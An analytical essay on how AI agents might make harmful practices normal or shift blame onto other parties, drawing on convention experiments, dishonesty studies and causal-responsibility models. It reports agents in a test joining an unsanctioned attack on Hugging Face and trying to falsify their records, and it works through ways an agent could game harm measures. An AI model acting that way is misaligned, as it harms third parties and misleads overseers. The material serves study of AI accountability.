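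Populations built from each of four models, three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on a single name, as did populations of 200 agents. The agents had not always preferred the winning name at the start. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically no preference. By the third interaction the figure was 56.3%, and M usually became the convention. A population of agents could therefore adopt a practice even if a company had tested a single agent and found no tendency toward it.

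Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established name. They gave every agent a memory of complete agreement on one name and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other. Once this minority was large enough, the whole population switched. The size needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name was already established. The lowest figure is about one agent in a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents gave up the weaker name without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% from controlled experiments with people.

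*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of committed agents needed to switch a population from one convention to another, and found that it could differ greatly by direction. In one population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible to bring about directly became possible by way of a third convention, though fewer than 10% of two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

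The position of the committed agents matters too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using response probabilities taken from four language models. Where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median committed minority needed to tip the network was 3% if it held the best-connected positions, 16% if its members were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. An agent that deals with thousands of businesses could therefore influence common practice more than its market share suggests.

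These percentages do not apply directly to a harmful practice. In the naming game, an agent gains only by matching its partner, whichever name they use. A company earns money from an unrequested fee whether or not its competitors charge one, and it may lose customers to those that don't. Whether the fee spreads would depend on those incentives as well as on any tendency to imitate.

Critics have also argued that the results look the same as data leakage, in which models reproduce material from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this argument overlooks the collective preference for certain names and the tipping points. The dispute matters here because a model that had only learned how a well-known game turns out might not copy other agents when it manages bills.

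A social norm requires more than shared behavior. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that norms depend on shared expectations, and that researchers who study norms in populations of language models must find ways to observe those expectations. Shared behavior is enough for a statistical default, but a prescriptive default would need evidence that the agents, or the people they deal with, regard the behavior as required or permitted.

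### A harmful practice among agents

A harmful practice spread among AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, so the practice spread both because the agents shared the same training and because they copied one another.

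Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The share rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed an early success. Harmless conventions also spread. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently without knowing of the first, and by July 13 about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. METR also found an agent that explicitly copied the idea. When copies of a model behave alike, it can therefore be hard to tell whether they copied each other or came up with the same idea independently.

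At least one agent cited the conduct of others as a reason for taking part in the attack. It acknowledged that the attack went beyond its assignment, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR presents this as a good description of how agents overrode ethical constraints, but does not count how many agents reasoned this way. Separately, an agent decided how long to wait before replacing a shared file by looking at how long another agent had waited, which it called a precedent.

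METR used AI systems to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but had no time to check the results in detail. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the automated scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 were doing work another agent had assigned them, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. There was no category for agents that joined because others were doing so. One researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The high participation rate therefore does not show that agents joined because many others had.

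The spread of the attack also did not lead the agents to regard it as permitted. METR found that agents often recognized their behavior as unintended, and it found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Joining had become usual on the board while the rule against it remained clear, so joining would fit a statistical default but violate a prescriptive one.

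The statistical answer also depends on which agents we count. Over 90% of the board's long-standing users joined the attack, compared with about 58% of all its users and no more than a few percent of the agents OpenAI had launched. If the default action is whatever most comparable agents do, then counting only the board's users would make joining the attack the default and excuse the attackers. A default utility for Hugging Face would be harder to move, because companies in general can still expect not to be attacked, however many agents join an attack on one of them.

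### Delegation and dishonesty

People can also make a practice more common by delegating it to AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so it paid to lie. In some versions, an AI system reported the result for them. Participants could give it explicit rules, choose its training data, or set a general goal that favored either profit or honesty.

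Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a goal or choose training data than when they had to give explicit orders. When they set goals, honesty fell to 12–16%, according to Neuroscience News, which cites the Max Planck Institute. Scientific American quotes one participant's hint to the AI: "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

The machines' compliance increased cheating further. Köbis and colleagues found that people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* adds that prohibitions had to be highly specific to work, which may make them impractical. Similarly, a company that uses an AI agent to manage bills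 could ask it for more revenue and get fees the company never requested.

These experiments measured what people and machines did, not whether anyone came to see cheating as normal. The preference for vague instructions suggests that people did not, since someone who thought cheating was acceptable would have little reason to avoid asking for it directly. But the false reports would still count toward a statistical default, so delegation could lower that default even while everyone involved disapproved of cheating. The scope for this is already wide. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development points out that AI now manages investment portfolios, screens job candidates and can fill out people's tax forms.

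### Does AI conduct change what people think is normal?

A few experiments come closer to measuring what people regard as usual or acceptable. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) gave participants in a die-roll task advice that promoted either honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or generated by AI. It then asked them how appropriate and how common it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. Their answers did not differ between human and AI advice, and human and AI advice also had similar effects on how honestly they reported their rolls. This suggests that people don't discount advice about a norm because a machine wrote it. But the experiment tested only the effects of advice, and a practice can also become common without anyone recommending it.

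*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 29 people discussed giving to charity with five AI agents that argued for it. Each person could give up to $5. When the agents resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, average donations rose from $0.23 before the discussion to $1.04 after it. With dissimilar agents, they rose from $0.16 to $0.38, which fell just short of statistical significance. People in groups with similar agents also rated donating as more common and more appropriate within the group. One participant explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

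This is the most direct evidence that a group of AI agents can affect what people see as the norm, but it is weak. The experiment was small, had no comparison group without agents, and did not separate the effect of the agents' example from that of their arguments. Most people also already approve of donating, and persuading them that an unrequested fee is acceptable would probably be harder.

A larger experiment found hardly any effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) analyzed data from 236 people who played a game in groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Some participants learned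 that the fourth player was an AI, and others believed it was a person.

The label had no detectable effect on contributions or on how acceptable people found various amounts. People gave more when others had given more in the previous round, but the bot's strategy had no significant effect, and a bot that gave nothing did not noticeably reduce what others gave. However, participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell that one player never contributed. A practice might have more influence if people can see it, or if most members of a group follow it.

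*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added bots to ten groups of people that had already agreed on a name. The bots made up between 15% and 35% of each group and acted as a committed minority promoting a new name. Experiments of this kind put the human tipping point at about 25%. Bots can therefore help overturn a human convention when people gain by coordinating and have no stake in which option wins. None of these experiments tested whether making a harmful AI practice more or less common changes whether people count it as harm.

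### By-product or strategy

A practice can lower a standard even if it spreads for other reasons. For example, a company may add fees to make money. Because its agents handle many accounts, the usual level of well-being drops, and a milder verdict follows as a by-product of scale. If an agent, or the company behind it, spreads the practice partly to get a milder verdict, then the milder verdict is part of a strategy, though customers lose the same amount in both cases.

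The two would look different in an agent's choices. In the fee example with λ = 1, a revenue-maximizing agent that considers each account separately waits until half the accounts carry the fee before charging it. If the agent charged the fee earlier to lower the default, and would not have done so if the default were fixed, the falling standard would explain its choice. Training that rewards low measured harm could favor this behavior even without an explicit plan.

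None of the experiments or incidents described here documents an AI system spreading a harmful practice to escape a verdict of harm. In the experiments on conventions, the researchers programmed the committed agents to promote a name. But the results show that a person or company might deliberately shift a convention among agents with little effort. Passaro and colleagues point out that this requires only persistent agents in well-connected positions, without any tampering with the other agents.

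Many agents in METR's investigation looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read those records and disqualify them for obtaining answers improperly. METR found small-scale tests of ways to falsify the records in about 7% of the transcripts. Falsifying records could hide improper conduct, but it would not change the standard for judging that conduct.

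## Does another party's wrongdoing clear an AI that relied on it?

An AI agent can contribute to damage and leave the wrongful act to someone else. Suppose an agent that manages a company's bills passes customers' payment details to a contractor, who uses them to make unauthorized charges. The legal doctrine of intervening causes addresses such situations. As Halpern and Hitchcock describe it, people are not causally responsible for an outcome if their action led to it only through a later agent's deliberate action or some very improbable event.

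A normality ordering reproduces part of this doctrine. If the agent's step was careless, it is still a cause, though another party's malice makes it a lesser one. If the step was routine, the ordering can clear the agent completely, unless the model also includes what the agent foresaw or intended.

### Anne, Bob and the spilled gasoline

Halpern and Hitchcock work through an example from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. Lawyers treat Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously.

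The model has six variables: whether Anne is negligent, whether she spills the gasoline, whether Bob is careless, whether he is malicious, whether he throws the cigarette, and whether there is a fire. Anne spills the gasoline exactly when she is negligent. Once she has spilled it, Bob throws the cigarette if he is careless or malicious. The fire requires both the spill and the cigarette.

Typically nobody is negligent, careless or malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock also rank these faults by how abnormal they are, using the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. A negligent person should have been aware of a risk, a reckless person knew of it and went ahead, and a person who intended the harm ranks highest. In this story, Bob's carelessness in not noticing the gasoline is the least abnormal fault, Anne's negligence is more abnormal, and Bob's malice is the most abnormal.

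In the best witness for Anne's negligence, she is careful and spills nothing, so there is no fire even though Bob still throws his cigarette. In the best witness for Bob's fault, Anne still spills the gasoline but Bob doesn't throw his cigarette. Each witness removes one person's fault and keeps the other's, so the more normal witness is the one that keeps the milder fault.

| Bob's state of mind | Fault that remains if Anne is careful | Fault that remains if Bob throws nothing | Stronger cause of the fire |
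|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence | Anne's negligence |
| Malicious | Bob's malice | Anne's negligence | Bob's malice |

Bob's malice therefore ranks above Anne's negligence as a cause, but her negligence is still a cause. The actual world contains both faults and each witness contains only one, so every witness is more normal than the actual world and counts. Halpern and Hitchcock offer this as a model of the legal judgment, but under the legal doctrine Anne would not be a cause at all. On their model, an AI agent in Anne's position would still be a cause of the damage, though people would be more inclined to name Bob.

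### When the agent's own step is routine

An agent is cleared more fully if its own action is normal. Let S be 1 if the billing agent shares a customer's payment details, and W be 1 if the contractor sets out to misuse them. The contractor has no other way to get the details. The customer loses money (L = 1) only if both happen, so L = min(S, W). As with the unrequested fee, the loss lowers the customer's utility from 1 to 0.6. Fraud is atypical, but sharing is typical because companies routinely give contractors such details.

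In the actual world, S, W and L are all 1. In the world where the contractor is honest, the agent still shares the details but the customer loses nothing. That world is more normal than the actual one, so it is a valid witness and the fraud is a cause of the loss.

To show that the sharing was also a cause, we need a world in which the agent doesn't share, the contractor is still dishonest and the customer loses nothing. In that world S takes a less typical value than it actually did and nothing else becomes more typical, so the world is less normal than the actual one and doesn't count. Making the contractor honest as well would not help, because the customer would then be safe whether or not the agent shared the details. There is no other witness, so the sharing is not an actual cause of the loss. For the same reason, nobody calls oxygen the cause of a fire, even though the fire needs it.

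Anne remained a cause because her negligence was abnormal. Under the ordering here, the agent's step is not a cause because it was normal, but the contractor's fraud is. If this kind of fraud became typical, the world with an honest contractor would also be less normal than the actual one. Neither act would then count as a cause, and the model would contain no cause for the customer's loss of 0.4.

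A modeler could try to prevent this by adding the agent's purpose to the model. Suppose the contractor pays a commission, and the agent shares the details only because it wants the fraud to happen. Intending harm is the most abnormal state of mind on the legal scale. Without that intention, the agent would not have shared the details and there would have been no loss, so the intention appears to be a cause.

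But if sharing is still typical in its own right, the world without it is more normal than the actual world in one respect and less normal in another. The two worlds then can't be ranked, and the agent is cleared again unless the modeler decides that the bad intention matters more. Halpern and Hitchcock allow such decisions and make one when they rank Bob's malice against Anne's negligence. If the agent would have shared the details anyway, its purpose made no difference to the loss, and adding that purpose to the model changes nothing.

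Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm doesn't have this problem, because it contains no normality ordering. If the agent had not shared the details, the customer would have lost nothing, even with a dishonest contractor. So with a default utility of 1, the agent's act harmed the customer by 0.4, however routine it was. The contractor's act also harmed the customer by 0.4, because the definition does not divide one loss between two parties. Batman likewise harmed Robin by keeping the golf clubs, even though Eve committed the robbery.

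The drawback is that the verdict doesn't distinguish much between contributors. If the fraud also needed a bank to process the payment, the bank harmed the customer by 0.4 too, even if it had no reason to suspect anything. This is acceptable if "harm" is morally neutral, but a court would need another test to distinguish the bank from an agent that was counting on the fraud.

Richens and colleagues' measure depends on the default action instead. If the default is to share details as other companies do, the agent did no harm. If the default is not to share them with this contractor, the harm is 0.4.

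### Long chains

An agent might also try to put many steps between itself and the damage. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss such a chain, citing Regina v. Faulkner, an Irish case from 1877. In their version, a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum aboard a ship. The ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's suffers a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. His widow sues, and the court rules that negligently lighting the match was not a legal cause of the death. The reported case was a criminal appeal about whether a sailor who burned a ship while stealing rum was guilty of arson, so their version is better read as an illustration than as a precedent.

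In their model, the match leads to the suicide only if there is rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, insurance from Lloyd's and an executive who is mentally unstable. A witness for the match must include all four of these atypical conditions, because the suicide would not have depended on the match without them. A witness for Lloyd's loss needs to include only the executive's instability. That witness is therefore much more normal, so the loss is a stronger cause than the match. The match is still a weak cause, because the world without it is more normal than the actual one, but the court in the story rules it out as a cause.

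The weakening depends on how abnormal the necessary circumstances are, not on distance or the number of links. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a strong letter of recommendation that wins one candidate a job. The runner-up takes a job elsewhere and displaces a third candidate, who moves to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child who later dies. Lewis counted the letter as a "sensitive" cause of the death, because it led to the death only under an elaborate set of conditions.

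Adding ordinary intermediaries would therefore do little to excuse an AI agent. An agent that wants the damage to happen also has a reason to choose a reliable route, one that doesn't depend on rare conditions. The exception is an agent that waits for rare conditions to occur. Suppose it shares the details only after learning that a contractor has both a dishonest employee and an unsecured database. The ordering would treat the sharing as a weak cause at most, because those conditions are rare, even though the agent knew they were in place. Beckers and colleagues' definition makes no allowance for rare conditions, so under it the agent would have done the full harm.

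### How people judge the other contributor

People make similar judgments, though usually less sharply. If an outcome requires two factors and one of them is abnormal, people see the other as less of a cause. Psychologists call this supersession. *Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) opens with Carter v. Towne, an 1870 case in which the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child found it and was injured. The court decided that the mother and aunt's negligence meant the seller was not the cause of the injuries.

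Kominsky and colleagues tested the effect in four online experiments. In each, one factor stayed the same while another was either normal or abnormal, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the unchanged factor had caused the outcome.

In the first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends while her husband Bill either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. In the second, Billy and Suzy log in to a central computer at the same moment, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. Company policy either permits or forbids Billy's login. In the third, Billy and Suzy arrive at an office and set off a motion detector, and their boss has either asked Billy to come or told him to stay away. In the fourth, Alex wins a board game by getting heads on a coin and a high enough total on two dice, which must be above 2 in one version and above 11 in the other.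 The table gives the average ratings when the outcome required both factors.

| Experiment (participants recruited) | Factor rated | Rating if the other factor was normal | Rating if it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends (60) | Sue's purchase | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Computer (120) | Suzy's login | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector (240) | Suzy's arrival | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Board game (120) | The coin flip | 5.19 | 2.88 |

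One possible explanation is that people want to excuse the innocent party from a bad outcome. The bookend experiment couldn't rule this out, because participants thought worse of owning the pair when Bill had stolen half of it. In some versions of the computer experiment, however, the deleted emails contained dangerous viruses, and participants regarded their deletion as good. Nobody needed an excuse for that outcome, but Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy broke the rule.

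According to Kominsky and colleagues, the effect occurs because people can easily imagine a rule-breaker having followed the rule. Had the rule been followed, Suzy's login would not have been enough to delete the emails, so her contribution seems to depend on chance. This explanation predicts no drop when either factor alone would have been enough, and the third and fourth experiments found none.

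The drops range from about one point to more than two on a seven-point scale. The largest came from an unlikely dice roll, which involved no wrongdoing. The stories differ too much for a close comparison, but bad luck seems to lower the ratings about as much as bad conduct does. An AI agent could therefore seem less of a cause because its action did damage only in combination with a rare malfunction.

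But Sue and Suzy did nothing wrong and had no idea what the other person would do, so it is reasonable to see them as minor causes. The experiments don't show that people would be as lenient toward someone who expected the theft or relied on it.

### A measure of causal strength

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turn this explanation into a formula. Suppose people judge whether a factor C caused an outcome by imagining alternatives. Sometimes they imagine that C was absent and ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur, which tests whether C was necessary. At other times they imagine that C was present and ask whether the outcome would have followed even if other circumstances had been different. This tests whether C was sufficient. P(C) is the probability of imagining C as present, and it is higher the more normal C is. The strength of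 C is then:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Suppose the outcome requires both C and another factor A. Without C there is no outcome, so C's necessity is 1. With C present, the outcome follows only if A is present too, so C's sufficiency is P(A), the probability of imagining A as present. The formula becomes:

strength = 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A) = 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A))

Let C be an AI agent's step and A another party's act. Suppose the AI's step is routine, with P(C) = 0.9. If the other party's act is equally normal, the strength of the AI's step is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. If the other party's act is a serious wrong, with P(A) = 0.1, the strength falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. These probabilities are only illustrative.

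| AI agent's step | Other party's act is normal, P(A) = 0.9 | Other party's act is abnormal, P(A) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, P(C) = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Abnormal, P(C) = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Another party's wrongdoing lowers the strength of the AI's step by 0.72 if that step is routine, but by only 0.08 if it is abnormal. An agent would therefore gain most by making its own step common and leaving the wrongful step to someone else. The same calculation gives the contractor's fraud a strength of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so someone would still get the blame. If either step alone were enough to cause the harm, the strength of the AI's step would be P(C), whatever the other party did.

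Unlike the normality ordering, the formula doesn't remove a routine step altogether. The AI's strength reaches zero only if people always imagine its step as present and never imagine the other party's act. The formula also describes people's judgments, not how much damage an act does, so a strength of 0.19 doesn't mean that the customer lost less or that the agent caused 19% of the loss.

Two experiments by Icard and colleagues, each with 480 recruits, support the part about an agent's own conduct, which is that acting normally makes a contributor look like less of a cause. When an outcome required two people's acts, participants rated one person's causal role at 5.61 out of 7 if that person had broken a rule and 3.37 if not. In stories about probability, they rated an improbable event at 5.58 and a probable one at 4.58.

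The formula doesn't specify how people combine an act's frequency with whether it is allowed. Icard and colleagues cite a study by Roxborough and Cumby in which administrative assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to take them but always did. People still tended to say that the professor caused the shortage and the assistant didn't. If a rule forbids sharing payment details, an AI agent would probably gain less from how common sharing is than a frequency of 90% suggests.

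The formula also predicts that another party's wrongdoing protects an actor less if the actor has done wrong too. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, using five stories and 1,000 participants. In one story, Brook and Sam take a library's last two copies of a new book. Each either borrows a copy properly or is barred because of late fees and slips one into a bag. A third reader then finds none left, and participants rate how much Sam caused the shortage.

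Across the five stories, misconduct by the other person lowered the rating by 0.88 points if the person participants were judging had behaved properly, and by 0.43 if that person had also misbehaved. Gill and colleagues found the same pattern with 3,000 participants and stories about faulty machine parts and organs, where the drops were 1.49 and 0.92.

Misconduct thus reduces the protection but leaves much of it in place. In the formula, the size of the drop is proportional to P(C). If the drop in ratings is also proportional to P(C), the library result and others like it suggest that misconduct roughly halves P(C), a much smaller reduction than from 0.9 to 0.1. An AI agent that broke a rule could therefore still look like less of a cause because someone else broke one too.

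### Foreseeing or intending the wrongdoing

Courts have tests for cases where an actor should have foreseen the wrongdoing. The story of Anne and Bob comes from Watson v. Kentucky and Indiana Bridge and Railroad (1910), in which gasoline spilled from a derailed tank car and a man struck a match nearby. The Kentucky court held that the railroad would be liable if the man had been careless but not if he had acted maliciously, because the company did not have to anticipate other people's crimes. The crime would excuse the railroad only because it was unforeseeable.

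That allows an exception when the crime is easy to foresee. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a third person's crime does not end an actor's liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the actor negligent. A warehouse owner who leaves the doors unlocked in an area with many burglaries cannot escape liability by pointing out that a burglar took the goods. Similarly, if the billing agent's records show that the contractor has defrauded customers before, the risk of fraud is what makes the sharing careless.

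Icard and colleagues' formula partly agrees with this test. If people expect the fraud because it happens often, its probability, P(A), rises. Raising P(A) from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the causal strength of the AI's routine step from 0.19 to 0.64. An agent that relies on someone else's wrongdoing needs that wrongdoing to be likely, which limits how far the wrongdoing can excuse the agent. The limit may be weaker in practice, since people also see fraud as abnormal because it is wrong, however often it occurs.

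The normality ordering provides no such limit if the agent's step is routine. Making the fraud more common can stop it from being a cause, but doesn't make the sharing a cause. To apply a foreseeability test, a modeler would have to include what the agent knew and treat sharing with that knowledge as abnormal. The test also requires evidence of what the agent knew or should have known, which may be harder to get than evidence that it shared the details.

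The case against an actor is stronger if it intends the other party's wrongdoing. Courts have separate rules against procuring someone else's wrong, and people's judgments about manipulation also support this view. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), gave 78 participants a story in which a government destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version the government causes the destruction to provoke the attack, and in the other it does so by accident. The workers don't know which is true.

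Participants agreed more strongly that the government deserved blame when it had planned the attack (an average rating of 6.27) than in the case of the accident (5.05). They blamed the workers less when the attack was planned (4.35, compared with 5.32), although the workers' situation was the same in both cases. In supersession, the wrongdoer takes causal responsibility away from the other contributor. Here, some of the blame moved away from the people who did the killing.

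In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always intended to provoke an attack, but the workers attacked either the village it intended or a different one. The workers got slightly less blame when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27). The government got about the same blame in both versions (6.05 and 6.01), so it wasn't excused when its plan went partly wrong. Phillips and Shaw conclude from a further study that intention matters because people see the manipulator as directly causing the manipulated person to act.

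Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, looked for the features of manipulation that produce such results. They ran seven experiments in which one person's action led to another's. In one story, a tourist drops a drug into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he knocks over a man, who dies. The experiments separated whether the manipulator acted intentionally, foresaw the effects, intended the other person's act, intended the final outcome, and bypassed the other person's reasoning, as the drug does. Bypassing reasoning most reduced the responsibility that participants assigned to the manipulated person.

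An AI agent that gives a dishonest contractor an opportunity to commit fraud doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, so the contractor would probably keep most of the responsibility for the fraud. That doesn't clear the agent, because people can hold two parties fully responsible for the same outcome.

However, Phillips and Shaw also cite studies in which people blamed someone less for a selfish result if that person had used an intermediary, even if the person knew what the intermediary would do and had involved them for that reason. Phillips and Shaw's own studies did not include a government that attacked the village itself, so they can't show whether acting through the workers reduced the government's blame. Intending the wrongdoing seems to make blame harder to escape, but acting through someone else may still reduce it somewhat.

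### Dividing causality between people and AI

The contributors in all of these experiments were people, objects or events, and people may judge AI differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of stories in which someone hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses. Participants from the United Kingdom and the United States rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so these ratings may indicate how a jury would judge such cases.

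In some versions, a user instructs an AI system, which does the hacking. In others, Carro and Lagnado swap the roles. The instruction is either to hack bank accounts or just to make money, in which case whoever receives it chooses to hack.

| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Causal rating of the instructor | Causal rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| User instructs AI | Hack bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
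| User instructs AI | Make money | 51 | 80 |
| AI instructs user | Hack bank accounts | about 56 | about 84 |
| AI instructs user | Make money | about 26 | about 92 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants saw the user as more of a cause than the AI. They still rated the AI 62 as a cause, so the user's wrongful order did not clear it.

The versions in which the AI gives the instruction are closer to the case of an AI that relies on someone else's wrongdoing. When the AI only asked for money and the person chose to hack, the AI's rating was about 26, roughly half that of a user in the same position. When the AI told the person to hack, its rating rose to about 56, compared with 82 for a user who gave the same order. Participants were more willing to clear an AI than a person when someone else carried out the crime. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see AI as less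 autonomous.

The lowest rating went to an AI that had given no sign of wanting a crime. No story included an AI that took a routine step because it expected a person to misuse the result, so it is unclear whether people would treat such an AI more like the one that asked for money or the one that ordered the hacking.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. The company had either released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks, or had not tested for this. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had only asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, which is a little surprising because the developer's misconduct was necessary for the outcome. Gill and colleagues' results may partly explain this, since the AI had also done something wrong, which weakens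 supersession.

The last study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the tool's causal rating was 78 and the language model's was 69, compared with 80 for an undivided system. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the instruction was the same. A company could therefore make its customers seem less of a cause, and the planning part of its system slightly less, just by describing the system as two components.

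## If several causes were each enough, does anyone count as the cause?

In the fraud example, the customer's loss required both the agent's step and the contractor's. By contrast, harm is overdetermined when two or more causes operate and each alone would have been enough. Every contributor can then truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway.

A customer has $50 in the bank. An AI agent that manages one company's billing charges the account an unrequested $60 fee, and a rival company does the same. The bank collects both fees in one overnight batch, and by morning the account is overdrawn. Either fee alone would have overdrawn it. The overdraft lowers the customer's utility from 1 to 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the size of the overdraft and, for now, the cost of the fees themselves.

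Let A be 1 if the agent charges its fee, R be 1 if the rival charges one, and O be 1 if the account is overdrawn. Then O = max(A, R), the same equation as for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started.

### Two fees and no culprit

To test the agent's fee under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, we set A to 0 and may hold other variables only at their actual values. The account is still overdrawn because the rival charged its fee, so AC2 fails and the agent's fee is not an actual cause. The rival's fee fails the same test. The account stays in credit only if we remove both fees, so the pair is the only actual cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives the same result for the forest fire, where the only cause is the lightning and the arsonist together.

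H2 requires that the act caused the worse outcome. Either fee alone would have been enough to cause it, so under H2 neither fee harms the customer. Together, the fees do a harm of min(1, 1) − 0.6 = 0.4, but no single agent charged both. If the rival had not charged a fee, H2 would have assigned the full harm of 0.4 to the agent. The rival's wrongful fee therefore lowers the harm assigned to the agent to zero.

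The underlying definition of cause comes from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Halpern calls each member of a joint cause "part of a cause" and notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. Beckers and colleagues also define "part of a cause" in their longer article, but they don't use it in their definition of harm. None of their examples has two operating causes that were each enough. An obvious fix is to allow parts of causes in H2, so that each fee does a harm of 0.4.

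This repair would also attribute harm to innocent parties. Suppose the other charge is the customer's $60 monthly insurance premium instead of a rival's fee. The premium is part of the joint cause, so the insurer would do a harm of 0.4 by collecting money it was owed. The repair would also give the wrong answer about the bodyguard's antidote. Nobody poisoned the coffee, so the victim would have survived without the antidote, and Halpern's definition sensibly concludes that the antidote alone did not cause the survival. But the antidote and the absence of poison form a joint cause, so the repair would count the antidote as a cause. Halpern's definition avoids this mistake because it doesn't count part of a joint cause as a cause, which is also why it finds that neither of the two fees is a cause.

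Richens and colleagues' basic measure also attributes no harm to either company. If the default action is to leave the account alone, the customer's utility under that default is still 0.6, because the other company's fee overdraws the account. Their more general version follows particular causal paths and, according to Beckers and colleagues, can reproduce the effect of holding variables at their actual values. That doesn't help here, because the other company did charge its fee.

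The definition excuses the companies only for the damage that their fees do jointly. Suppose each fee also costs the customer 0.02 directly, so that utility falls to 0.56. Removing one fee would raise it to 0.58, so each company does 0.02 of harm. The definition counts these small losses but not the overdraft, which is ten times as large as the two combined.

An agent that tries to avoid measured harm would have a reason to act when others do. The earlier agent, for example, maximizes revenue minus λ times the measured harm, with λ = 1 and each fee worth 0.2 to its company. If we again leave out the direct cost, the agent scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for charging alone, 0.2 for charging alongside the rival, and 0 for not charging. If the rival charges with probability q, the agent's expected score from charging is 0.2 − 0.4(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 50%.

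A penalty based on this definition would therefore reward agents for matching each other, as the naming game did. Copies of one model might be especially good at matching, because each could predict what the others would do.

### A routine payment as cover

The older definition of actual cause is stricter with the two companies, because it counts each fee as a cause of the overdraft. In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a dry forest. They count each match as a cause of the fire, even if either alone would have burned down the whole forest. Their definition lets us suppose the second match was not lit, and then check whether the fire depends on the first.

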